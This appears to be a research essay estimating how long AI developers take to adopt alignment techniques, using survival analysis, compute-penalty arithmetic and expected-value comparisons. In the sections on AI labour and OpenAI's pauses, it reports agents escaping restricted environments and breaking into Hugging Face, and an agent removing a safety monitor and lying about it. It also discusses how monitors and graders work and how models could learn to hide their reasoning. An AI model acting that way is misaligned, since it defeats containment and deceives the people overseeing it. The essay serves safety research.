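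It is also wrong to count an unfinished wait as complete. Gross and colleagues counted LED lights as taking 24 years, although LEDs made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in UK homes in 2016 and hadn't reached the paper's threshold for widespread use. If LEDs take more than 29 years, the median for replacement products rises from 27 years to 29.

A list of adopted techniques also leaves out recent ones that developers haven't adopted yet. Inoculation prompting came out in October 2025, so a list compiled a year later could show a lag of at most 12 months for it. If developers had needed two years to adopt it, it wouldn't be on the list. Recent techniques therefore appear only if they were adopted quickly, which makes adoption look as if it is speeding up even when it isn't.

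Applying one group's average to another is also a mistake. In Gross and colleagues' sample, the median lag was 43 years for ways of generating electricity and 27 years for consumer and other end-use products. Using the end-use median to predict the lag for a typical way of generating electricity would have given an answer 16 years too short.

A famous average in medicine is that research takes 17 years to reach practice. *How long does biomedical research take?* points out that three estimates of 17 years measured different parts of the process. One added together stages measured in different studies, and Morris and colleagues reported that this sum could be as much as 23 years once it reflected the range in one of its components. That estimate comes from a review by Balas and Boren, who also did their own analysis of nine clinical areas. According to *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right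 story about implementation science?*, they found an average of 15.6 years from a landmark study to use in half of cases. Reaching reviews and textbooks took only 6.3 of those years, so someone who stopped measuring there would have missed more than half the wait.

### A worked estimate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers judge the fit of ten techniques when they are published. Developers adopt all six that fit well, after waits that add up to 7 years. They have adopted none of the four that fit badly, which have waited 16 years in total. (The six real lags also add up to about 7 years, if every uncertain date is resolved in favour of the shorter lag.)

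The six successes took an average of 1.2 years (7/6). Treating the other four as finished raises the average to 2.3 years (23/10), which is still too low because they have not finished.

Reliability engineers face the same problem when some machines are still working at the end of a test, and they have a better method for handling it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe this method for military equipment. Engineers add up the running time of every machine, including those that haven't failed, and compare the total with the number of failures. Applied to alignment techniques, the method would count adoptions instead of failures.

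The method assumes a constant adoption rate λ, so that the chance of a technique still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). If developers make d adoptions during T years of total waiting, the likelihood of that record is proportional to

λ^d · e^(−λT)

Its logarithm is d ln λ − λT, which is highest where d/λ = T. The best estimate of the rate is therefore d/T, and the best estimate of the average wait is T/d. With six adoptions in 23 years, the average is

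23/6 = 3.8 years

This is more than three times the average for the successes, entirely because it counts the time the other four have spent waiting.

By the same arithmetic, if a quarter of promising medical discoveries reach a trial within 20 years and the rate stays constant, half will take more than 48 years. That is twice the 24-year median for the successes, although the two figures have slightly different endpoints.

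But the 3.8-year average assumes that all ten techniques share one adoption rate. If fit speeds adoption, 3.8 years overestimates the wait for techniques that fit well and underestimates it for the four that fit poorly. Those four need their own estimate, but none of them has been adopted, so the formula gives a rate of zero and an infinite average wait, which isn't useful for planning research.

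The 16 years can still rule out a short average. If the true average wait is m, the chance of seeing no adoptions is e^(−16/m):

| True average wait | Chance of no adoptions in 16 years |
|---|---|
| 1.2 years | About 1 in a million |
| 3.8 years | 1.5% |
| 5.3 years | 5% |
| 10 years | 20% |
| 23 years | 50% |

By convention, researchers reject values that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. Solving e^(−16/m) = 0.05 gives

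m = 16 / ln 20 ≈ 5.3 years

so 5.3 years is a 95% lower bound on the average. It isn't a forecast, and there is no corresponding upper bound, because an average of a century would explain the record even better. Engineers who need a single number often use the 50% value, here 23 years. PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations*, part of the documentation for the company's reliability software, warns them to interpret it very carefully, since it is only the value that makes seeing nothing as likely as a coin landing heads.

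These figures depend on several assumptions that are doubtful for alignment techniques:

- The chance of adoption is the same every year. In reality it is close to zero until a technique works at scale, and it may fall later if researchers lose interest. A pretraining technique can also enter only when a run begins.
- The techniques wait independently. If all four needed the same improvement in training software, the 16 years would be closer to one wait of four years, and the lower bound would fall from 5.3 years to 1.3.
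- Researchers sorted the techniques by fit before they knew the outcome, as blind scoring would require.
- Developers will adopt every technique eventually. Otherwise the average wait isn't finite.

### Turning a compute penalty into time

For techniques that need extra compute, there is another way to express the disadvantage in years. Suppose the largest training runs grow by a factor of g each year, and a technique needs k times as much compute to produce an equally capable model. A developer that uses it on today's largest run gets what an ordinary run would produce with 1/k of the compute. Frontier runs were that size t years ago, where g^t = k, so

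t = ln(k) / ln(g)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts g at 5 since 2020. Selective gradient masking, with its penalty of about 6%, would leave a developer

ln(1.06) / ln(5) = 0.036 years

behind, or about two weeks. For weight-sparse models, the low end of the estimated penalty is 100-fold:

ln(100) / ln(5) = 2.9 years

Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the growth rate. The rate could also fall. The biggest companies have been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total chip production once that share is large. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Slower growth makes the same penalty worth more time:

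| Compute needed for equal capability | g = 6 | g = 5 | g = 4 | g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% more | 12 days | 13 days | 15 days | 23 days |
| Twice as much | 4.6 months | 5.2 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 100 times as much | 2.6 years | 2.9 years | 3.3 years | 5 years |
| 1,000 times as much | 3.9 years | 4.3 years | 5 years | 7.5 years |

These figures measure how far a model would trail the frontier, not how long its developer would need to catch up. If a developer trained a weight-sparse model at the end of 2026 and the 100-fold penalty held at that size, the model would be about as capable as an ordinary one from early 2024. Under the same penalty, a weight-sparse model from the end of 2030 would match an ordinary one from early 2028. The developer would never catch up, because its competitors' compute grows as fast as its own.

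The gap closes only if the penalty shrinks. If research halved the penalty every year (another invented rate), going from 100-fold to twofold would take 5.6 years. The length of that wait depends on the researchers' progress, not on the growth of compute.

A twofold penalty might be commercially tolerable. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best model with public weights on its index of cybersecurity skills, matched the leading closed models of six or seven months earlier. That lag is slightly longer than the five months for a twofold penalty. A weight-sparse model would be about five times as far behind as GLM-5.3.

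The gap can also vary by subject within one model. Shilov and colleagues looked at what happens if a developer keeps the unablated version of a gradient-routed model for trusted users. In their default set-up, that version was bad at biology, with a compute penalty of 85% on biology text. A version with looser routing reduced the penalty to 30% and did slightly better than an ordinary model on general text. Deleting its biology weights still removed most of its ability in biology. At frontier growth rates, a 30% penalty would leave biologists two or three months behind and other users no worse off. These models were small, and the penalties may differ in large ones.

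The conversion counts only growth in compute, but developers also find better training methods. If these help both kinds of model equally, the gap is shorter. For example, if better methods made each unit of compute three times as effective every year, g would be 15 and a 100-fold penalty would equal a gap of 1.7 years. The formula also covers only training. Weight-sparse models need the extra compute again for every answer, so a company that accepted being three years behind would still have an extremely expensive product.

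### Too young to judge

The best objection to this argument is that most of the poorly fitting techniques haven't had time to succeed. By October 2026, 24 months had passed since the first paper on gradient routing, 11 since the first on weight-sparse models, and about 29 since the May 2024 paper that defined guaranteed-safe designs, for a total of 64 months without an adoption. The formula that gave 5.3 years for the invented techniques gives only 21 months for these. If their true average lag were 65 months, the same as RLHF's, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no adoptions yet. The real record therefore can't show that these agendas are slower than RLHF was. It is also skewed, because people discuss them as slow agendas partly because nobody has adopted them.

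These methods are also untested at frontier scale. No sensible developer would put a method that has worked at 5 billion parameters straight into its most expensive training run, even if it required few code changes. The lack of adoption may be due more to the state of the research than to poor fit.

Poor fit can keep a technique immature, though. A university group can test inoculation prompting by fine-tuning an open model, but testing GRAM at a realistic size would require pretraining a large model from scratch, which few groups outside the big companies can afford. Poor fit therefore causes some of the delay that looks like ordinary research time, and adoption lags leave out this part of the time to payoff.

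### Techniques that may never be adopted

Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to reach frontier capabilities. If they are right, the adoption lag for those models has no finite value, and any average that includes them is meaningless. It makes more sense to ask how likely adoption is by a given date. Let p be the chance that developers ever adopt a technique and m the average wait if they do. With a constant rate,

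P(adopted within t years) = p × (1 − e^(−t/m))

Suppose one technique has a 30% chance of ever being adopted and an average wait of five years if it is. Another is certain to be adopted, but with an average wait of 24 years. After five years, the chance of adoption is 19% for both. After 20 years, it is 29% for the first and 57% for the second. If a technique hasn't been adopted after a few years, we therefore can't tell whether it will be adopted late or probably never.

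A research agenda can pay off even if its original technique doesn't. For example, bridges from a sparse model to an ordinary one might help a developer find a problem in a commercial model, which would be an effect on a deployed system. The relevant lag would then be closer to that of post-hoc interpretability.

Adoption doesn't guarantee a payoff. For 25 years, according to Morris and colleagues, doctors widely used the drug lidocaine as a preventive treatment after heart attacks without evidence that it worked. An alignment technique that spreads quickly because it is easy to add could also be used for years without evidence that it works.

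### Which past cases to learn from

Any forecast for these agendas has to start from some set of similar past cases, known as a reference class. The available ones differ by a factor of more than ten even within AI:

| Past cases | Recorded time | Closest current proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training techniques after RLHF | 0 to 14 months | GRAFT | GRAFT needs changes to the optimizer |
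| Pretraining data filtering | About 19 months | Selective gradient masking | Filtering needed no new training code |
| RLHF | 65 months | An agenda that needs a new stage | RLHF made the product better |
| Mixture-of-experts | 85 months, or 44 from the GPT-3 API | Interpretable architectures | Mixture-of-experts made models more capable |
| Electricity generation | 39 to 55 years | Guaranteed-safe designs | Power stations last for decades |

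GRAFT is a post-training technique, so a lag of months is plausible once somebody shows that it works on a frontier model. Gradient routing also includes pretraining methods, which belong to a class with longer lags, and that is a good reason not to give the whole agenda a single forecast.

RLHF is the only adopted alignment technique that had to create its own place in the pipeline, so it is the closest precedent for other poorly fitting agendas, though one case can't show how much lags vary. Its 65-month lag may overstate the time they would need, because the lag is only 29 months when counted from the launch of the GPT-3 API, and developers are now much larger and release models more often. But it may understate the time for an agenda that changes pretraining and offers customers no noticeable benefit, since RLHF left pretraining unchanged and gave customers better answers.

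The energy record is the better comparison for guaranteed-safe designs. Gross and colleagues cite an argument by Grubler and others that energy transitions are slow when several technologies, infrastructures and institutions must change together, and when the benefits go mainly to society instead of the buyer. Guaranteed-safe designs have all of these features. But adoption times for energy technologies don't apply directly to AI, because a utility may keep a power station for 40 years, while an AI company replaces its models within months or a few years.

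The total time a technology takes to spread can also be a poor guide to the technology itself, as gas turbines show. Efficient gas-fired power stations took 46 years from invention to widespread use in the UK. A European restriction on generating electricity from gas was in force for 15 of those years, and after it ended in 1990 the stations took only five years to spread. If the obstacle to a guaranteed-safe design is that nobody requires one, its lag will depend on when that changes, which can't be predicted from the age of the research or its fit with training pipelines.

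Mixture-of-experts is the closest precedent for interpretable architectures. Developers took at least 44 months to adopt it, even though cheaper computation gave them a strong commercial reason to do so. An architecture that makes models easier to interpret but no more capable will probably take longer, unless customers or regulators come to value interpretability as much as developers valued those savings.

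## What could shorten or lengthen the wait from here?

These precedents come from years when people wrote nearly all of the training code. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, which should shorten the engineering part of the wait. OpenAI showed in 2026 that it will pause training and restructure its research systems when it thinks safety requires it. But none of the safeguards it described adding needed a new architecture or a new pretraining run, so there is less reason to expect a shorter wait for techniques that need either one.

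### AI agents as engineers

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

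A comment on a LessWrong post by the researcher Thomas Kwa explains why producing more code need not speed up research by the same factor. Suppose each result needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work. If coding took half of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous would only double the number of results and the amount of code. Code output could rise eightfold only if coding had taken at least seven eighths of the time. More likely, people are producing code that they would once have skipped. Anthropic gives examples, including a batch of over 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

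In September, Anthropic proposed a more direct measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

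The best outside evidence on the overall effect comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It interviewed Anthropic's staff and analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. Its main result, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

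Anthropic's own assessments had been more cautious. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, the company concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. According to thezvi, Anthropic later estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Opus 5.5. A sustained doubling is therefore possible but not established.

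### What a rebuild would still wait for

Anthropic has already noticed that human code review has become a bottleneck. Engineers call the general principle Amdahl's law. If one part of a job takes a share a of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Here is what that might mean for a technique like GRAM, the modular form of gradient routing, which changes pretraining. All the durations are invented:

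| Step | Months without AI | Months with coding eight times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging the training code | 12 | 1.5 |
| Reviewing the code | 3 | 3 |
| Medium-sized test runs | 6 | 6 |
| Waiting for a pretraining run to begin | 6 | 6 |
| The pretraining run | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 19.5 |

Coding takes 40% of the rebuild time at first, so making it eight times faster speeds up the whole rebuild by a factor of only 1.5. Even if coding took no time, the rebuild would still take 18 months.

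AI helps most with steps that have a fixed goal and a quick check. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the correctness tests. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic cautions that these numbers don't represent speed-ups in real training, but writing fast code for an unusual architecture is the same kind of task. AI could have helped OpenAI's weight-sparsity team reorganise the codebase that kept the team from using its faster software, though it couldn't have stopped existing chips from wasting computation on scattered zeros.

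Proofs can also be checked quickly, so formal verification should benefit more than most agendas. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that one of the company's recent models began to resolve open mathematics problems, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). If models can do that, writing proofs may soon be a minor obstacle, though people will still have to decide what to prove.

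Small-scale research can also speed up a lot. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April, AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of a performance gap the weak supervisor's training closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Selective gradient masking and GRAM also have promising results on small models but none at the frontier, and more small experiments can't show whether they work there. Larger experiments need compute, and Mint reports that only about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute went to safety work in one sample week in July.

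AI labour may not safely shorten review either. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. The code for gradient routing decides where a model stores dangerous knowledge. If an agent broke that code without anyone noticing, a developer could release a model that still had the knowledge, believing it had been removed.

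AI labour may also help techniques that fit existing pipelines more than those that fit poorly. Anthropic describes most progress in AI as a cycle of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which is the kind of work Claude does best. A researcher can repeat that cycle many times in post-training in the time one pretraining run takes.

The wait can become shorter in months but longer when measured by progress in capabilities. If capabilities improve 1.9 times as fast as before, they advance as much in 19.5 months as they used to in 37. The rebuilt pipeline would arrive sooner than it would have without AI, but the models in use by then would be more capable.

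### What OpenAI's pauses paid for

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned run longer, restarting it on 28 August under stricter requirements. In September, another model reached the live internet from an environment meant to be isolated. OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. It also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its flagship model.

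Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. The company said the decision was unrelated to any security incidents, according to a TechCrunch report cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

These delays give a rough idea of what developers are willing to pay. The formula that turned extra compute into lost time also works backwards. If the largest training runs grow fivefold each year, a delay of t years costs as much progress as needing 5^t times as much compute:

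| Delay | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|
| 11 days | 5% |
| Two weeks | 6% |
| Six weeks | 20% |

By this measure, OpenAI's August pause set it back about as much as selective gradient masking would have, if the method's penalty of roughly 6% held at frontier scale. The comparison probably makes gradient masking look better than it is, because OpenAI continued other work during the pause and nobody knows the penalty for a frontier model. Even so, it suggests that a penalty of a few per cent wouldn't rule a technique out. For weight-sparse models, by contrast, the lowest estimated penalty is 100-fold, which equals a delay about 25 times as long as Anthropic's.

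OpenAI used its pauses mainly to improve containment and monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company estimates that this adds 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors. These classifiers are closely related to the probes used in post-hoc interpretability. OpenAI was therefore willing to use noticeably more compute to monitor its models' internal activity, with a method that didn't change their weights or architecture.

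OpenAI may have had reasons besides fit for that choice. Its immediate problem was catching misbehaving agents, which gradient masking would not have solved because it removes knowledge. Monitoring was also easier to test. When OpenAI replayed the July incident in a simulation, the upgraded system could have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the real agents reached Hugging Face.

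Containment did require a substantial rebuild. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes virtual machines, restricted sandboxes and research clusters with no internet connection. In August, a significant number of training and evaluation jobs had to wait until engineers could move them to more secure environments. This is the closest 2026 example of a developer accepting a poor fit under pressure, and it weakens the claim that developers won't rebuild anything for safety. But OpenAI rebuilt the systems around its models, whereas gradient routing and interpretable architectures require changing how the models themselves represent or learn things.

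### Safety cases and shared limits

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the idea to safety-critical industries. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI can't yet meet the standards of rigour in aviation and nuclear power.

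The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists OpenAI's guidelines for developers. Developers should clean the training tasks so that models don't earn rewards for cheating, adjust the graders to penalise attempts to exploit a test, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. They should also isolate the training environment and keep records that an agent can't alter. All of these measures fit in or around reinforcement learning, a stage that developers already run. The guidelines cover only that stage, so they put no direct pressure on anyone to change pretraining.

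Safety cases could still help the slower agendas later, depending on what reviewers accept as proof of safety. If an independent reviewer considered good behaviour in tests insufficient, a developer might have to show what its model was computing or prove what the model could not do. An interpretable architecture might then be worth some lost performance. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases internally and acknowledged that its new requirements slowed releases, so at least one developer is willing to wait.

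Transparency laws probably put less pressure on developers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A company can write such a document about the methods it already uses. The EU's watermarking rule was more effective because it required a particular result. A comparable rule for the slower agendas might require developers to remove certain knowledge from any model they release to the public, and auditors would need a way to check that it was gone.

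Pachocki's proposal of 22 November would change the incentives more. He suggested that developers agree not to let their models' log-perplexity fall below some value until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the systems that monitor a model's chain of thought. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-4 scores about 0.91 and the model that began solving open mathematics problems scores about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, those scores correspond to typical probabilities of 40% and 47%.

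Such a limit would let a weight-sparse model catch up, because ordinary models would stop at a known level. If the sparse model needed 100 times as much compute to match an ordinary one, and its compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach that level 2.9 years later. An interpretable architecture might also help researchers reach the milestone that lifts the limit, so developers would have a reason to fund it.

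This depends on a proposal that no other company is known to have accepted. Perplexity also does not measure the gains from reasoning before answering, and developers test on different data. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI then called for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. According to InfoCom, they did not say how anyone would enforce the limits.

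### When the recipe changes

A technique's fit can change while its inventors are still improving it. Lambert and Timbers show that DeepSeek went through five post-training recipes in 16 months. It used one round of reinforcement learning for V3 in December 2024 and several stages for R1, then combined reasoning and ordinary answers in a single model for V3.1. For V3.2, it trained six specialists, fine-tuned a general model on their outputs and finished with reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. By V4, in April 2026, it was training a general model to imitate its specialists.

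DPO shows how a technique can drop out of training recipes. Olmo 3's recipe still included it in December 2025, but none of the 2026 recipes that Lambert and Timbers outline does, although some developers may still use it to train their specialists. DPO works as well as it ever did, but developers came to rely on reinforcement learning, the part of RLHF that DPO had let them skip.

The specialist recipe could also shorten the wait by making a new technique less risky to try. A developer could train only its coding specialist with GRAFT, the version of gradient routing that uses adapters, and delete the adapter that had learned to cheat. It would then train the general model to imitate the cleaned-up specialist. If the experiment failed, the developer would lose one specialist instead of the whole post-training run. Lambert and Timbers don't report that anyone has tried this.

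Imitation would transfer some techniques and not others. The general model learns to give the specialist's answers, so it could learn to answer honestly. It would not copy the specialist's internal structure, so imitating a weight-sparse specialist would produce an ordinary, unreadable model. Imitation also would not remove knowledge that the general model gained in pretraining.

Applying a technique across a whole model could also become harder, because the general model imitates a different specialist for each subject. The coding specialist could teach it to cheat on tests even if a separate safety specialist behaved perfectly. A developer using inoculation prompting might therefore need to reword the prompts for ten specialists instead of one.

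Monitoring a model's chain of thought is another technique that depends on the rest of the pipeline. It became useful when developers trained models to write out their reasoning, because a monitor could read about a plan to cheat before the model carried it out. OpenAI monitors complete chains of thought and actions for Astra, but the company has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. If the written reasoning stops revealing what a model is doing, developers could run the same monitors just as easily but would learn much less from them.

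To protect these monitors, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that automated graders not see a model's reasoning, because rewarding how the reasoning looks could teach the model to hide its intentions. This rules out a different place to add a technique to the training pipeline. A technique that read the chain of thought and rewarded honest steps would have fitted a reasoning pipeline in 2024, but a developer following the guidelines could not use it in 2026.

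Methods that read a model's internal activity are the obvious candidates to replace chain-of-thought monitors. Post-hoc classifiers are further along, since OpenAI already runs them.

### Larger runs and a moving target

*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 AI chips, in its largest training run yet. The run's length isn't known, but if it lasted 90 days, 100,000 chips would have used 216 million chip-hours. An extra 6% would be about 13 million, or roughly 650 times what Tice and colleagues used to train one small model from pretraining through midtraining. Although the penalty is still only 6%, the amount of compute a company could lose by trusting an untested method grows with each generation of models.

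According to Anthropic, every current frontier model uses the Transformer architecture, and a better architecture may come along only once in several years. Meanwhile, engineers keep making ordinary Transformers more efficient, and some of their improvements won't work for weight-sparse versions. If the 100-fold penalty halved every year, it would fall to twofold in 5.6 years. If ordinary models also gained 20% in efficiency a year from improvements that sparse models can't use, the penalty would fall by only 40% a year, and the wait would be 7.7 years.

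AI labour could shorten or lengthen that wait, depending on where developers direct it. In this example (all the rates are invented), doubling the pace of research on both kinds of model would cut the wait from 7.7 years to 3.8. Doubling it only for ordinary models would raise the wait to 11.9 years. Companies earn their money from ordinary models, so most of their AI agents will probably work on those.

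Competition makes it harder to redirect that effort. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company mainly changes who is in the lead. OpenAI says its own pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage when it couldn't tell whether other developers had comparable standards. A developer that accepted a weaker model for interpretability would face the same disadvantage for as long as it kept the architecture.

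Competition also makes companies more secretive. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions to METR's report by saying that the details could give others a road map for going faster. That concern is reasonable for safety as well as business reasons. But outside researchers can't easily design a technique for a pipeline they can't see, and if a company does adopt their work, they may not find out for years.

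## How much poorly fitting research is worth doing if time may be short?

Some poorly fitting research is worth doing even if advanced AI is expected fairly soon, because it may achieve more than a quick technique would and can help without any developer adopting it. But an agenda that needs six years loses much of its expected value if advanced AI may arrive in three. Researchers disagree about both when advanced AI will arrive and how much such research would help, and a modest change in either estimate can change whether an agenda is worth pursuing.

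### The case for favouring fit

Google DeepMind has made the most direct case for fit. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore aim for an "anytime" approach, one that the company could put in place quickly whenever it became necessary, and focus on measures that are easy to apply to current training pipelines. Other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but they think it unclear whether those will be ready in time. They also expect capabilities to grow without sudden jumps. A developer could then test a measure on one generation of models and correct it before the next, and a technique that fits the pipeline would get more of these tests.

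*What's the short timeline plan?*, a forum post by a member of the AI testing group Apollo Research, makes stricter assumptions. It describes a company that expects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 and won't accept a delay of more than three months. AGI here means AI that can match skilled people at most mental work. The post also assumes no change to the core architecture and no major breakthrough in interpretability.

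If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a three-month delay sets a company back about as much as needing 50% more compute. Selective gradient masking would probably add much less than 50%, although the company might not have time for a new pretraining run. Weight-sparse models would add far more than 50%.

### An illustrative comparison

The expected value of an agenda is roughly

value = chance of having enough time × chance of adoption × benefit if adopted

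Suppose, with invented numbers, that agenda A is a post-training technique that produces useful results in one year, and agenda B is a new architecture that takes six. Developers are much more likely to adopt A, but B would do five times as much good if adopted.

| Agenda | Chance of enough time | Chance of adoption | Benefit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, taking 1 year | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.76 |
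| B, taking 6 years | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.75 |
| B, if it takes only 3 years | 0.75 | 0.3 | 5 | 1.13 |
| B, if the chance of having 6 years is halved | 0.25 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.38 |

The first two rows are practically equal. Shortening B to three years makes it worth about 50% more than A, while halving the chance of having six years makes B worth half as much. There is little evidence in the record of how long the slower agendas will take, so nobody can rule out either case. B is worth more than A if the chance of having enough time for it is above 51%.

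Published forecasts fall on both sides of that line. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known proponent of short timelines. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks within a year, and a 37% chance that it won't do so before January 2033. With those figures, A is worth 0.72 and B about 0.56. Ord sees only about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. If B took five years, it would be worth 1.2 on his forecast, while A would be worth at most 0.8 on any forecast.

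Even if one agenda is worth more, not everyone should work on it. The first few researchers on a problem usually add more than the hundredth does. Suppose that four times as much effort only doubles an agenda's value. If a and b are the values of A and B with all the effort behind them, and x is the share of effort that goes to A, the total is

a√x + b√(1 − x)

which is highest when x/(1 − x) = (a/b)². B should then get 49% of the effort in its six-year version and 69% if it takes three years. It should still get 20% when it is worth only half as much as A. On Kokotajlo's forecast, its share is 37%.

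### Research that more people can't speed up

Researchers could do the quick work now and move to the slow work if AGI turns out to be further away. This plan makes sense if they can make up the lost time later. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that they can't make it up for some research.

In his simplified model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish, however many people are available. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years makes success impossible, even if doing so lets researchers finish all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

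Soares expects theoretical work to need the most uninterrupted time, because researchers may have to develop a flawed set of concepts before somebody trained in them can find better ones. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* similarly says that work that depends on one person thinking deeply and connecting many ideas has historically taken decades. Studying how existing models behave is easier to divide among many people.

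More people could speed up some poorly fitting research. For example, several engineers could share the work of writing distributed training code for GRAM, the modular version of gradient routing. But defining harm for a guaranteed-safe design, or discovering how to keep a much larger sparse model readable, may depend on ideas that a bigger team wouldn't find much faster. The case for starting now is strongest for these parts of the slow agendas. If B's six years can't be shortened and AGI is seven years away, B would finish in time if it started now, but a two-year delay would make it finish a year after AGI.

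However, starting early helps only if the work can finish in time. Soares expects at most a handful of years between the first rudimentary AGI and the point where it is too late. In that case, a 25-year problem would remain unsolved even if researchers started today. He was mainly criticising people who justify advancing AI capabilities by the alignment research they do along the way. His argument supports slowing AI down at least as much as it supports working on slow agendas.

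### Leaving the work for AI to finish

The calculation for B assumes that the research is worthless if time runs out. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) disagrees in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, arguing that AIs may eventually be able to continue an unfinished research agenda. People can direct that work better if they already understand the problem. Without such agendas, they would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. The main example is agent foundations, the theoretical study of how agents form goals and make decisions, but the argument could also apply to a half-finished interpretable architecture.

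Commenters on the post disagreed about whether anyone would direct AI to such work. Nikola Jurkovic argued that AI agents will pursue an agenda only if a company's leaders, or AIs those leaders trust, choose it, and that researchers should therefore work on making their agendas credible. johnswentworth replied that outsiders could use nearly the best models, as they do today. Lucas Teixeira thought the companies' control of compute would leave outsiders unable to compete, and Thane Ruthenis suggested companies might stop selling access to their strongest models. Compute looks like a serious constraint, because Anthropic devotes only a small share of its research compute to safety, and an unpopular agenda would probably get little of that.

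Charbel-Raphaël accepted that an unfinished paper is better than nothing but guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. Such research also takes time away from work on existing models or policy, and if it starts from a mistaken idea, AI could entrench the mistake. He added that people who already do long-term research have a motive to believe the argument for it.

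His tenfold reduction still changes the comparison. If B keeps a tenth of its value when time runs out, its expected value with an even chance of having six years is

0.3 × 5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.83

which puts it slightly ahead of A. When the chance of having six years is only 25%, B rises from 0.38 to 0.49, still well behind. It would have to keep about a third of its value to draw level.

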